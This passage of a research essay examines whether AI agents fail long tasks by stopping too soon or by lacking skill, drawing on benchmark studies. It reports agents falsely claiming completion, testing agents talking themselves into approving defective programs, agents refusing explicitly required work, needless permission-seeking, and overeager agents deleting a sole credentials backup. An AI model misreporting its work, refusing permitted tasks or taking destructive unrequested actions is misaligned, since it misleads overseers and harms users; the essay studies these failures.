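# Do AI agents fail long tasks because they stop too soon or because they cannot do the work?

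## Two explanations of why agents fail long tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses again, until the model or the software around it ends the work. Agents write programs, run experiments and search documents, sometimes for many hours. They succeed less often as tasks get longer. Evaluators summarise this pattern with a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The two main explanations for this decline are that agents stop too soon or hold back when they could have finished, and that they cannot do the work because they make mistakes, fail to repair them and plan badly.

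Suppose a company gives an agent eight hours to write a program that reads scanned invoices and enters the amounts in its accounts. After two hours the agent submits a program that reads typed invoices but fails on handwritten ones, and so gets half of a test batch right. A run is everything from the agent's first action to its submission. The declared budget is the full eight hours, though the agent used only two. The agent runs in a harness, software that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) defines as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right place. The harness also determines whether the model may end the run. Many harnesses accept a submission as final, but others have a stop hook, a rule that blocks the agent's attempt to finish and prompts it to keep working.

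Agents often stop with most of their budget unused. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a benchmark of 36 research-engineering tasks with budgets of two to twelve hours. In 66% of those runs the agent ended the work, at a median of 32% of the budget. This result fits either explanation, since an agent may stop that early because it tends to quit or because it cannot find anything else to try.

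The explanations come apart once the harness refuses the submission. If the trouble was a tendency to stop, the invoice agent turns to the handwriting and its results climb over the remaining six hours. If the trouble was a lack of skill, six more hours bring little: the agent rewrites the same faulty routine, breaks the part that handled typed invoices, or submits the old program again. (Some researchers treat knowing when to stop as a skill in its own right, which blurs the line.)

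The answer affects how far anyone can rely on a model continuing to fail at long tasks. A prompt usually can't supply a missing skill, but a few lines of text may keep a model from stopping too soon. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, from August 2025, gave developers a short passage telling the model to keep going until it had resolved the request and not to ask the user to confirm assumptions.

### A counterfactual test

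Disposition means what an agent tends to do with its ability, especially whether it keeps working, holds back or stops. Competence means what it can achieve if it keeps working, and includes planning, accurate steps and recovery from errors. A failure is dispositional to the extent that the agent would have succeeded, with the same knowledge and skill, if it had continued or acted more boldly. It is a failure of competence to the extent that continuing would not have helped.

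"To the extent" matters, because most failures will be partly each. Write S for the score at which the agent stopped, C for the score the same model would have reached, on average, by working on to the end of the budget, and R for a level known to be reachable on the task. The distance from S to R is the run's headroom, and it splits in two:

R − S = (C − S) + (R − C)

The first bracket is the part due to disposition, and the second is the part due to competence. Suppose the invoice program handles 50 of 100 test invoices when the agent stops, would have handled 80 after eight hours, and a good programmer's version handles all 100. Then disposition accounts for 30 of the missing 50 and competence for 20. On tasks that an agent simply passes or fails, the same calculation works with probabilities of success instead of scores. The calculation assumes that the evaluator keeps the best version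 submitted. If only the last version counts, C can fall below S, because an agent that keeps working may damage what it already had.

A benchmark score at the deadline contains only S, so it mixes how well a model works with how long it works. Zheng and colleagues ranked the seven AutoLab models by gain per unit of declared budget, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came sixth and seventh. When they ranked the models by gain per unit of time spent working, these two came first and second. Some of that reversal is an artefact, because early gains come faster and these two models mostly worked early. But when they compared all seven models over the same early stretch of the budget, the two still ranked first and third.

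Nobody can observe C for a run that has stopped, so Zheng and colleagues approximated it with matched runs. For each run that stopped early, they found other runs of the same model on the same task that were still working and had scores within five points of the stopped run's at that moment. By the deadline, those runs had gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks with a 20-hour limit. The stopped runs would therefore probably have improved if they had continued. The comparison may still overstate the benefit of continuing, because agents may keep working specifically when they have a promising idea. When the matching on AutoLab also accounted for recent progress, the gain was between 4.7 and 8.4 points, but neither benchmark recorded what happens when a harness makes a stopped agent continue.

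How an agent is made to continue also matters. The message "keep working, the handwritten invoices fail" contains a diagnosis that the agent may have been unable to make, so any improvement that follows is partly the work of whoever wrote the message. The agent learns that the job is unfinished even from a plain "keep working".

### Where the distinction comes from

The test resembles the distinction Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. He assigned memory limits, distraction, shifts of attention and errors to performance, since a native speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. For agents on long tasks, memory lapses belong with competence instead, because an agent that loses track of what it did an hour ago cannot finish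 the job however persistent it is.

Developmental psychologists turned Chomsky's distinction into a method of removing a suspected constraint and checking whether the ability appears. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) recommends this method to people who study machines. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object in it floats without support, which suggests that they had the knowledge and lacked the motor control. The method can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts are wrong for it, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. A stop hook applies the same method to an agent by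 removing the option of quitting, so that the experimenter can see whether the ability appears.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) say that, roughly, a model has a capability if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed when it tried. An output counts as a try at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was aimed at that task, which doesn't imply will or effort. They test for this by looking at behaviour. In an addition question, for example, the answer should change when a number changes but stay the same when only the wording changes. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail the test and scores the rest, under several sets of background conditions. These conditions include prompts, so a model that succeeds only when a prompt tells it to persist still has the capability under their definition.

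This definition is hard to apply to long tasks for two reasons. First, a model either tries to answer a sum or does not, but the invoice agent tried for two hours and then stopped, so it is unclear whether its run counts as a try. Excluding every run that an agent ended early would remove two thirds of the AutoLab data, and Harding and Sharadin warn against claims about ability when a model tries in only a narrow range of cases. Second, some agents may finish only when the harness, the software around the model, keeps the plan and the records. Harding and Sharadin treat most such software as background but allow that very elaborate software in effect creates a new model, so it is debatable whether the competence belongs to the original model alone.

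### Behaviours that pass for giving up

The evaluation organisation METR made the most direct attempt to sort agents' failures along these lines in its 2024 guidelines on bringing out a model's full abilities in testing. METR called some failures "spurious", meaning that a little training data or a small change to the harness would remove them, and listed several of these that were disposition-based. It described its categories as reasoned guesses that no experiment had yet confirmed. The categories are still a useful start, because people use "giving up" for quite different behaviours.

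The simplest form of stopping too soon is early submission, where the agent hands in work that it could still improve with its remaining budget. METR gives the example of an agent that submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and many budgets are set in tokens instead of hours.

In a false completion, the agent also claims that the task is done. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this exactly for tasks with a target count. If the task calls for N valid items, an agent commits a false completion when it ends the run claiming success but an external checker has accepted fewer than N distinct items. On AutoLab, agents claimed completion in 86.7% of the runs they ended themselves. Not all of those claims were false by this definition, since a task that asks for the best achievable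 score has no fixed endpoint.

False completion, where an agent says it has finished a task when it hasn't, is also hard to classify. In a March 2026 article on harness design, Anthropic reported that agents judging their own work tend to praise it confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre. An agent that cannot tell its program is broken will stop too soon no matter how strongly it tends to persist, so the failure comes from its inability to check its work.

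An agent may also abandon the hard part of a task and keep working on the rest. METR lists agents that attempt only an easier version of the task, and agents that do a portion and suggest that someone else finish it. The invoice agent would be doing this if it silently dropped handwriting from the specification. Such an agent can use all eight hours, so measuring unused budget will not reveal the problem.

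Agents also stop to seek permission they don't need, waiting for an approval that nobody is there to give. Cai and colleagues count any question to the user before the target is met as premature stopping, but whether asking is a fault depends on the setting. According to OpenAI's guide to its GPT-6 Astra model, the model is more likely to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop where the user expected it to make reasonable assumptions and carry on. That suits a user at the keyboard, but an agent running overnight can lose the whole night waiting for a reply.

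Some agents stop early because of limits they impose on themselves. Anthropic's engineers found that some models began to wrap up as they neared what they took to be the end of their context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The engineers called this "context anxiety". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, condensing the earlier conversation was not enough to stop it, so they had to hand the work to a new agent with notes from the previous one. The behaviour was largely gone when they ran the same harness with the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5.

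METR suggested some signs of a disposition-based failure. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject can spot and correct it, it recurs, and it mostly errs in the same direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates the size of the task shows a disposition. METR counts it as a "real" limitation if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use.

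### Ways in which the work itself goes wrong

Failures of competence also come in several kinds. A slip is a single wrong step, such as when the invoice agent reads the tax column as the total or misunderstands how a library rounds numbers. A slip need not ruin the task if the agent notices and corrects it. Recovery fails when the agent does not notice the slip, or when it sees that the totals are wrong but repairs the wrong function. Anthropic saw a related failure in agents that tested other agents' programs. In early runs, the testing agent found real defects, convinced itself they were unimportant, and approved the program.

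A bad plan can ruin a run even if every later step is sound. When Anthropic added a planning agent to expand a one-line request into a full specification, the engineers told it to avoid detailed technical decisions because they feared an early error would cascade through everything built on it. Without the planner, the coding agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. That looks like timidity, but the agent may equally have been unable to see what a fuller application would need.

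Agents also lose track of what they have done, what remains and what the goal was. The failures METR calls "real" include forgetting the goal, struggling to use information from earlier in the run, and being unable to compress a long task's history into the space available. Cai and colleagues directly measure one symptom, repeated work, in which an agent resubmits items or retries failed ones to no effect.

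Two entries in METR's guidelines fit neither explanation: giving up on an approach too easily, and pursuing an unpromising approach for too long. METR classified both as "tradeoffs" because a simple correction that helps on some tasks may do harm on others. For example, telling an agent to be more persistent would help with the first problem and worsen the second.

### Changing willingness and ability separately

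The last few lines of a failed run seldom show why it failed. An agent that has lost track of its work may mistakenly report that everything is finished, and its transcript will look much like that of an agent that quit. An experiment can separate the two causes by varying them independently, which gives four conditions.

| | Ability unchanged | Ability changed |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness unchanged | An ordinary run, which the agent may end when it chooses | The agent gets a plan, a hint or a record of progress, and may still end the run when it chooses |
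| Willingness changed | A stop hook or a prompt to persist, with no help in the work | A stop hook or a prompt to persist, together with the help |

Suppose 20% of ordinary runs succeed. If a prompt to persist raises that to 60%, the main obstacle was disposition. If the prompt has no effect but a good plan raises success to 60%, the main obstacle was competence. The result would be harder to interpret if either change alone raised success to 25% and both together raised it to 70%. Agents told to persist would then be continuing without a good plan, and agents given a plan would be quitting before they had used it. It would be wrong to assign each cause a percentage of the failures, because removing one has little effect while the other remains.

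A stop hook is a less precise test than the table implies, because it keeps the agent running without removing its tendency to stop. The agent may fill the extra hours with idle steps. If adding a hook doesn't improve results, that is therefore weaker evidence of missing skill than if training the model to persist doesn't improve them.

Cai and colleagues come close to the full design with their benchmark, PushBench, where agents must collect or process a set number of items. They varied the controller, the part of the harness between the model and the task. Their standard controller lets the agent finish at any time. A completion-gated controller blocks the agent from finishing until the checker has confirmed the count, which, as they point out, does not make the model any better at finding or editing items. For the collecting tasks, a state-tracking controller does the same but also records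 what the agent has submitted, filters out duplicates and moves repeated searches on to new pages. Switching from the standard to the gated controller therefore changes willingness, and switching from the gated to the state-tracking controller adds help with the work. They tested help without an obligation to continue only roughly, with two agents that had added memory and ran under the standard controller. They deliberately kept individual items fairly easy so that a failure would not simply mean that an item was too hard. Their comparison therefore isolates persistence and bookkeeping, and it cannot show how the four conditions would compare on tasks with difficult individual steps.

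## The case that agents stop too soon

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for this view, that an agent's persistence in testing and revising its work predicts success better than the quality of its first attempt. Xu, Huang and colleagues based this on runs of 17 models on the AutoLab benchmark, which they built. Zheng and colleagues ran seven mostly newer models on the same tasks and make a narrower claim, that agents end runs that could still improve and that a lack of progress does not explain when they stop. Many people who build harnesses treat early stopping as a known fault and add prompts or rules to prevent it.

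In its strongest form, the argument is that agents leave much of their time unused, they stop whether or not the work is going well, and similar runs that continue improve. The conclusion is that at least part of the shortfall on long tasks comes from stopping and would disappear if the agents kept going.

### Benchmarks with room to improve

Each AutoLab task starts with a program that works but performs badly, and the agent must improve it before time runs out. Fifteen of the 36 tasks involve speeding up basic software such as sorting and compression routines. Ten are puzzles that depend on one key insight, seven involve training or serving AI models, and four require fast code for graphics processors. The agent can measure its progress at any time with a local test script.

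The score depends on how the agent's program compares with a reference solution that a human wrote and the agent never sees. On tasks where the aim is speed, Xu and colleagues use the formula

s = ½ × log(B/m) ÷ log(B/R)

where B is the running time of the starting program, R that of the reference solution and m that of the agent's program. They limit the result to between 0 and 1. An agent that matches the reference therefore gets only 0.5, so there is usually something left to gain. One task concerns attention, a core computation in language models. The starting program took about 750 milliseconds and the reference took 100. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut the time to 18 milliseconds through 44 rounds of revision over about 40 minutes, which works out at a score of about 0.93. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped.

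FrontierSWE gives agents longer to work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the current version dates from September 2026 and has 34 tasks with a limit of 20 hours each. They include rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, decoding speech from recordings of brain activity, and training a weather-forecasting model. Each model attempts each task five times, at its highest reasoning setting, and receives a score from 0 to 100%. Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that agents worked on the original version's tasks for an average of 11 hours each and failed to solve almost all of them. Stopping too soon does not obviously explain failures after that much work.

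### Persistence and success across models

Among the models Xu and colleagues tested, those that took more steps and worked longer tended to score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.68, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.36 and 0.35. Xu and colleagues attribute these two models' low ranks mainly to stopping too soon, because both often submitted after very little exploration, with most of the budget left.

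The correlation may also arise because skill produces persistence, since an agent that keeps finding improvements has a reason to keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro also doesn't fit the correlation well. It typically took 12 steps, compared with 57 for Claude Opus 4.6, but still came second with 0.50.

Xu and colleagues also read all 302 runs that scored zero, but their categories do not settle whether agents stop too soon or cannot do the work. One category, "capability gap", includes both wrong answers and agents that gave up early without improving on the starting program. Other agents had the opposite problem and never submitted. On the graphics-processor tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro took fewer than ten actions in 9 of its 12 attempts before time ran out, because it reasoned for so long between actions.

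A comparison of harnesses on 25 of the tasks is another reason for caution. In a harness whose prompt told agents to keep optimising after their first success instead of submitting, two of the weaker models scored 0.13 and 0.20 higher than in the standard harness. GPT-5.4, supposedly a clear case of premature stopping, scored 0.03 lower. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of telling agents to continue, but a lower score would be surprising if GPT-5.4 lacked only persistence.

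### When agents stop

Zheng and colleagues provide better evidence because they recorded how each run developed. Besides the AutoLab runs described earlier, they analysed 1,517 public FrontierSWE runs by nine models. Of these, 77% ended before the 20-hour limit. The median early ending came at 53% of the limit, or a little under 11 hours. FrontierSWE does not record why a run ended, but 98.5% of the early endings came shortly after the agent had submitted work for grading. This suggests that most of these agents submitted their work and stopped, and that few runs crashed.

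Models differ greatly in how long they persist. The table shows the AutoLab figures from Zheng and colleagues. The last column gives the points a model gained after the first 5% of the task's time budget, divided by the fraction of that budget it spent working.

| Model | Runs the agent ended itself | Median share of budget used | Gain per budget of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 21% | 118.6 |
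| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 21% | 122.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 64% | 78.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 63% | 68% | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 95% | 64.7 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 51% | 99% | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 100% | 59.9 |

All seven models worked on the same tasks in the same harness, so neither the tasks nor the harness can explain why some stopped earlier than others. The cause looks like a difference in disposition. However, the models that stopped earliest also made the fastest progress while they worked, so they may have tried their good ideas sooner.

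To get around this problem, Zheng and colleagues compared each model's three attempts at the same AutoLab task at the same point in the run. They divided the time budget into 40 steps, each three minutes long on a two-hour task, and checked which of the runs still going at each step ended there. The runs in each comparison had the same model, task difficulty and elapsed time, so none of these can explain why one agent stopped and another carried on.

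Zheng and colleagues found that agents were less likely to stop the longer they had gone without an improvement. Each doubling of the time since a run's last improvement multiplied the odds of stopping by about 0.59 on AutoLab and 0.65 on FrontierSWE. If agents stopped because they were no longer making progress, those odds should have risen.

The explanation seems to be that agents tend to stop soon after submitting work, whether or not it improved their score. A score can improve only when an agent submits something, so a run with a recent improvement also has a recent submission. Once Zheng and colleagues accounted for the time since the last submission, recent improvement no longer predicted stopping, but recent submission still did. Submissions made just before stopping set a new best score in 26% of cases on AutoLab and 30% on FrontierSWE, compared with 47% and 44% for the same runs'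 other submissions. The run's current score did not predict stopping either, so an agent was about as likely to quit when it was behind the same model's other attempts as when it was ahead of them.

Agents did respond to their results to some extent. On AutoLab, they stopped soon after 6% of the submissions that set a new best, compared with about 14% to 16% of the others. On FrontierSWE, agents were more likely to stop when a submission scored the same as the previous one, and also when it took them past the median final score of other models. The second pattern is consistent with agents stopping once their work was good enough by some ordinary standard.

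The timing does not show whether submitting prompts agents to stop, or whether agents that have already decided to stop save their work first, either. On AutoLab, about a fifth of the saved versions had descriptions that suggested wrapping up. The run ended within one step after 31% of these, compared with under 5% of the other versions. In both cases, the agents did not wait for a long stretch without progress before stopping.

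### What agents write when they stop

Zheng and colleagues used text patterns to sort the final messages from 443 AutoLab runs that agents ended themselves. In most of these messages, the agent claimed to have finished. Agents mentioned the time in only 3.4% of them, and they checked the clock in only about 10% of all runs. Few agents, then, stopped because they believed time was short.

About a quarter of the messages claimed that the agent had reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or the point of diminishing returns. These claims were somewhat informative, since another run of the same model on the same task overtook 24% of the runs that made them, compared with 46% of the runs with other claims of completion. In the overtaken runs, the model was evidently capable of a better result, at least on another attempt. In the rest, the agent may have been right that it could do no better, even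 if a more skilled engineer could have.

In about 11% of the stops, the agent had not decided to finish. In 5.0%, it announced its next step, but its turn ended before it took it. In 4.3%, it wrote a command as ordinary text, so the harness had nothing to run. In another 1.6%, it waited for approval from a user who was not there. Other runs of the same model overtook about two thirds of these runs, as we would expect if the work broke off at an arbitrary point. Excluding these stops, the share of AutoLab runs that agents deliberately ended as finished falls from 66% to a little under 60%.

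An agent can also sincerely claim to be finished because it has no memory of earlier work. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of engineering advice from Anthropic, describes projects that span several sessions, each of which starts without any memory of the last. An agent in a later session sees that much of the work exists and wrongly declares the whole project finished. Telling such an agent to persist may achieve little unless it also gets a list of what remains. The same summary describes agents that try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through, which doesn't suggest timidity.

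### Whether the stopped runs had more to gain

The most important figures in the case are the further gains of the matched runs that kept working: 4.8 points on AutoLab (95% interval 2.2 to 7.7) and 7.2 points on FrontierSWE (95% interval 4.6 to 9.3).

Some gain was almost certain because both benchmarks keep the best submission. The important questions are how large the gain was and whether the stopped agents would have achieved it too.

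On the second point, the gain remained when Zheng and colleagues matched the AutoLab runs more closely. It was 3.8 points when they allowed the runs to differ by up to ten points instead of five, and 6.6 when they allowed only two. Their highest estimate, 8.4 points, came from also matching on recent progress and has a wide interval of 1.8 to 13.8.

All of these criteria are based on scores and times, which indicate little about the state of the work. Two programs may both score 60 even though one has a clean design that the agent can easily extend and the other breaks whenever the agent changes it. If agents stop more often when their program is hard to extend, the gains of the matched runs overstate what the stopped agents would have gained by continuing.

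There is also a bias in the other direction. Some matched runs presumably stopped before the deadline too, so their average gain may understate what working to the end would bring. Nobody can tell from these records which bias is larger, because neither benchmark made a stopped agent continue. Zheng and colleagues calculated that starting a fresh run whenever an agent quits would raise scores by 4.4 and 3.5 points, but a fresh run can succeed where the old one was stuck, so continuing the old run may not bring the same gains.

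Even at face value, the gains are modest compared with the differences between models. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 32 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on a 100-point scale, so an extra five points or so would close only a small part of that gap. The average may hide larger gains for the models that stop earliest, but it gives little support to the idea that weak agents do worse than strong ones mainly because they are less persistent.

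### Unused time in machine-learning engineering

Agents also leave time unused when they train machine-learning models. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested agents on MLE-bench, a set of past contests from the data-science site Kaggle. In one experiment, they gave agents a single session and varied its time limit. Average results rose with the limit, but even when the prompt encouraged agents to use as much as 12 hours, the average session was far shorter.

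The prompt told agents to try out their design with small tests and then carry out exactly one full training run, and the rules forbade any more heavy training once that run succeeded. An agent whose run finished after three hours was therefore right to stop. The agents were also told to use the time, which at first makes this look like a clearer case of stopping early than AutoLab, but they could not use it for more heavy training. One can still object that the agent should have planned a bigger run, but a small plan may reflect a sensible fear of overrunning the limit, or a poor estimate of how long training takes.

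Brilliantov and colleagues also built an agent without this restriction. It works in one session for up to 24 hours, and if it ends its turn early, the harness sends it the remaining time and a prompt to continue. They evidently expected the agent to end turns early, but they do not report how often it did.

Results from this second agent suggest that an agent may leave time unused because it cannot easily check how much remains, even if it is not reluctant to keep working. When Brilliantov and colleagues gave the agent different total time budgets, its results at the same hour differed, which they take as a sign that it adapts its strategy to the time available. When they removed its tools for checking the remaining time and for running jobs in the background, the share of contests in which it earned a medal fell from 59% to 51%. Removing only the background tools did not lower that share.

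### Evidence of timidity

A truly timid agent would ask for permission it didn't need, settle for hedged half-measures or refuse to attempt the hard parts of a task. There is much less evidence of this than of early submission. On AutoLab, the agent was waiting for an absent user's approval in only 1.6% of stops, or about seven of 443 runs.

Internal pilot users of one Claude model in 2026 told Anthropic that it hesitated too much during agent work, stopped early, asked unnecessary follow-up questions and sometimes told the user to go to bed. This feedback shows that the behaviour exists, but not how often it happens or how much work was lost to it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report released with the model, also notes a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals, but it does so in a discussion of harmful requests and similar subjects, which has little bearing on whether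 an agent finishes a long job.

The number of questions an agent asks is hard to interpret. On complex tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on an Anthropic study. But complex tasks give an agent more to ask about, and the figure counts useful and needless questions together.

*Why AI coding agents actually fail (it's not the model)*, by the software vendor Faros AI, comes closest to measuring declined work. The company ran six coding agents on the same 100 programming tasks and sorted about 4,000 failed requirements by cause. In the largest group, the agents followed a boilerplate instruction so literally that they refused work the task explicitly required. The fault lies in how the agents weighed the two instructions, so a general push to be bolder might not correct it, even though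 the refusals look like timidity.

Other recent work finds agents too ready to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, in which one version calls for action and the other for restraint. All 17 models solved 36% of the action versions but only 9% of the restraint versions. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents received a casual request to tidy a folder that contained two junk files. Three of them also deleted a backup file with the only copy of a system's login credentials.

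Agents may stop too soon less often than they used to. Haoxing Du, writing about experiences with Claude models, recalls that many early agents failed because they gave up too much or too quickly, but finds newer models strongly inclined to act. When Du signed off from a conversation to do something else, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the message as permission to proceed.

These findings are evidence against general timidity, but they don't contradict the evidence that agents submit early. An agent can delete files without asking and still hand in a 12-hour task after three hours, because being willing to take a bold action is different from being willing to keep working. This fits the final messages on AutoLab, where most agents that stopped early wrote that they had finished and very few asked for permission. Some observers suspect that training is responsible, because developers penalise long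 outputs and train models not to loop endlessly, which may teach a model to stop as soon as its work becomes repetitive. This is a conjecture, but it would explain how an agent could act recklessly and still stop early.

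## The case that errors compound and agents recover and plan badly

Early stopping seems to explain only a small part of the gap between strong and weak models on AutoLab. The competence explanation is that a longer task gives an agent more chances to make mistakes. An agent that cannot find and fix them, or that started with a bad plan, will fail however long it works.

### How small error rates add up

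Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. It then completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it finishes about 90% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks. The length at which it succeeds half the time is

n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

which comes to about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%.

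In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula and draw the encouraging conclusion that a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy on a single step, from 99% to 99.9%, lets a model finish tasks ten times as long. Sceptics often cite the same compounding of errors as a reason why language models cannot handle long tasks.

Recovering from errors has the same effect as making fewer of them. If an agent makes errors at a rate e and repairs a share r of them before they do lasting damage, its effective error rate is e(1 − r). Repairing nine errors in ten therefore helps as much as making a tenth as many errors.

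| Error rate per step | Share of errors repaired | Length at which the agent succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 69 steps |
| 1% | 50% | 138 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 0.1% | None | 693 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Error recovery helps most when an agent repairs nearly all of its errors. Repairing half of them only doubles the length of task it can manage, but raising the repair rate from 90% to 99% multiplies that length by ten.

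The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that one error does not make the next more likely. It also ignores the time repairs take. Time-horizon models that assume a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failure per unit of task length, make similar simplifications.

The formula also gives the same result for quitting as for errors. An agent that never makes a mistake but has a 1% chance of giving up at each step gets through 69 steps half the time. If success declines as tasks get longer, that is therefore not evidence for either explanation until an experimenter rules out the other.

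### Errors when there is nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues tested a model on a task that left no room for bad planning or early stopping. They gave it a dictionary that paired each of 100 common five-letter words with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn they supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model did not have to plan, because the words it was given determined each step, and it needed no knowledge beyond the dictionary. It could not end the run, because the next word came whatever it answered.

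They tested versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on, so a small, constant error rate cannot explain the result.

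The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers when they did each separately. They did worse when they had to keep a running total over many turns.

The decline had two likely causes. The model's context was getting longer, and it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

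Even with an error-free history, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect "self-conditioning" and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next piece of text, since another mistake is likely to follow a history full of them. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

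Asking models to check their earlier work had mixed results. The checks used up the context faster, and some models made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the context worked better, but only because the latest total contained everything the model needed. An agent writing an invoice program cannot simply drop its first few hours of work from the context.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why the mistakes did not lower their accuracy.

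Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single response. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, so careless mistakes on simple steps probably cause few of the failures of current reasoning models. But real tasks contain harder steps, and the agent has to decide what the steps are.

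Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of agents that had failed at more realistic tasks. They counted cases where an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes, and estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. An agent may repeat mistakes because having them in its history makes it more likely to err, or because it has no better idea, and nobody altered these histories to find out which.

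### When a few steps cause most of the failures

One way to keep an agent's mistakes from leading it astray is to hide them from it. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried this in *LEAD* with two puzzles, giving the model the best strategy in advance. At each move, a fresh copy of the model received only the current position, chose one move and wrote down the new position for the next copy. This generally worked better than having one model write out the whole solution. But a model that receives only the current position cannot detect that an earlier move was wrong, so it can never correct one. Pushkin and Abbé call this a "no-recovery bottleneck". It results from their set-up, whereas most agents can look back at what they have done.

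Their results also show why the assumption of equally hard steps matters. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, the models had a low error rate on every move. In Checkers Jumping, where two rows of pieces must swap places, they made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. The hard moves mostly differed from model to model.

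Checkers Jumping takes 195 moves with 13 pieces on each side. Suppose a model is 99.99% accurate on 194 of those moves and 40% accurate on the remaining one. Its average accuracy is about 99.7%, so the formula predicts that it will succeed in 54% of attempts. It would actually succeed in 39%, and even perfect accuracy on the 194 easy moves would raise that only to 40%.

Repetition does not help with a step like this. Pushkin and Abbé had models choose each move several times and take a vote. This corrects random slips, because most of the choices will be right, but if a model consistently chooses the wrong move, the wrong move wins the vote. For o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, voting raised the success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a side, but the rate stayed at zero with 13.

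Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict the next eight moves whenever its votes disagreed, so that a bad choice might lead to a visible contradiction. They combined these predictions with others made from the previous position. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of attempts.

An agent that fails a step at random can succeed by trying again, so prompting it to continue may be enough. But extra time won't help if the agent keeps making the same mistake on a step, unless it finds a different approach.

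### How failures change as tasks get longer

Agents that use tools face more varied problems than those in puzzles. An early example was Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that Backlund and Petersson introduced in February 2025. Each decision was simple, but a run could exceed 20 million tokens. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that every model tested had some runs go off course because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop.

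In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how the causes of failure change with task length. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on four kinds of task: using websites, operating a computer by typed commands, controlling a simulated robot and querying databases. Their benchmark, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent that fails an eight-step purchase after 50 attempts has still failed a short task.

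To make tasks longer, they either inserted extra steps that the agent could not skip or joined several tasks together. They then had a language model read the failed runs and sort the causes into seven categories:

- **Environment:** the agent does not notice that something has changed or that a command has failed.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misunderstands it.
- **False assumption:** the agent takes something for granted without checking it.
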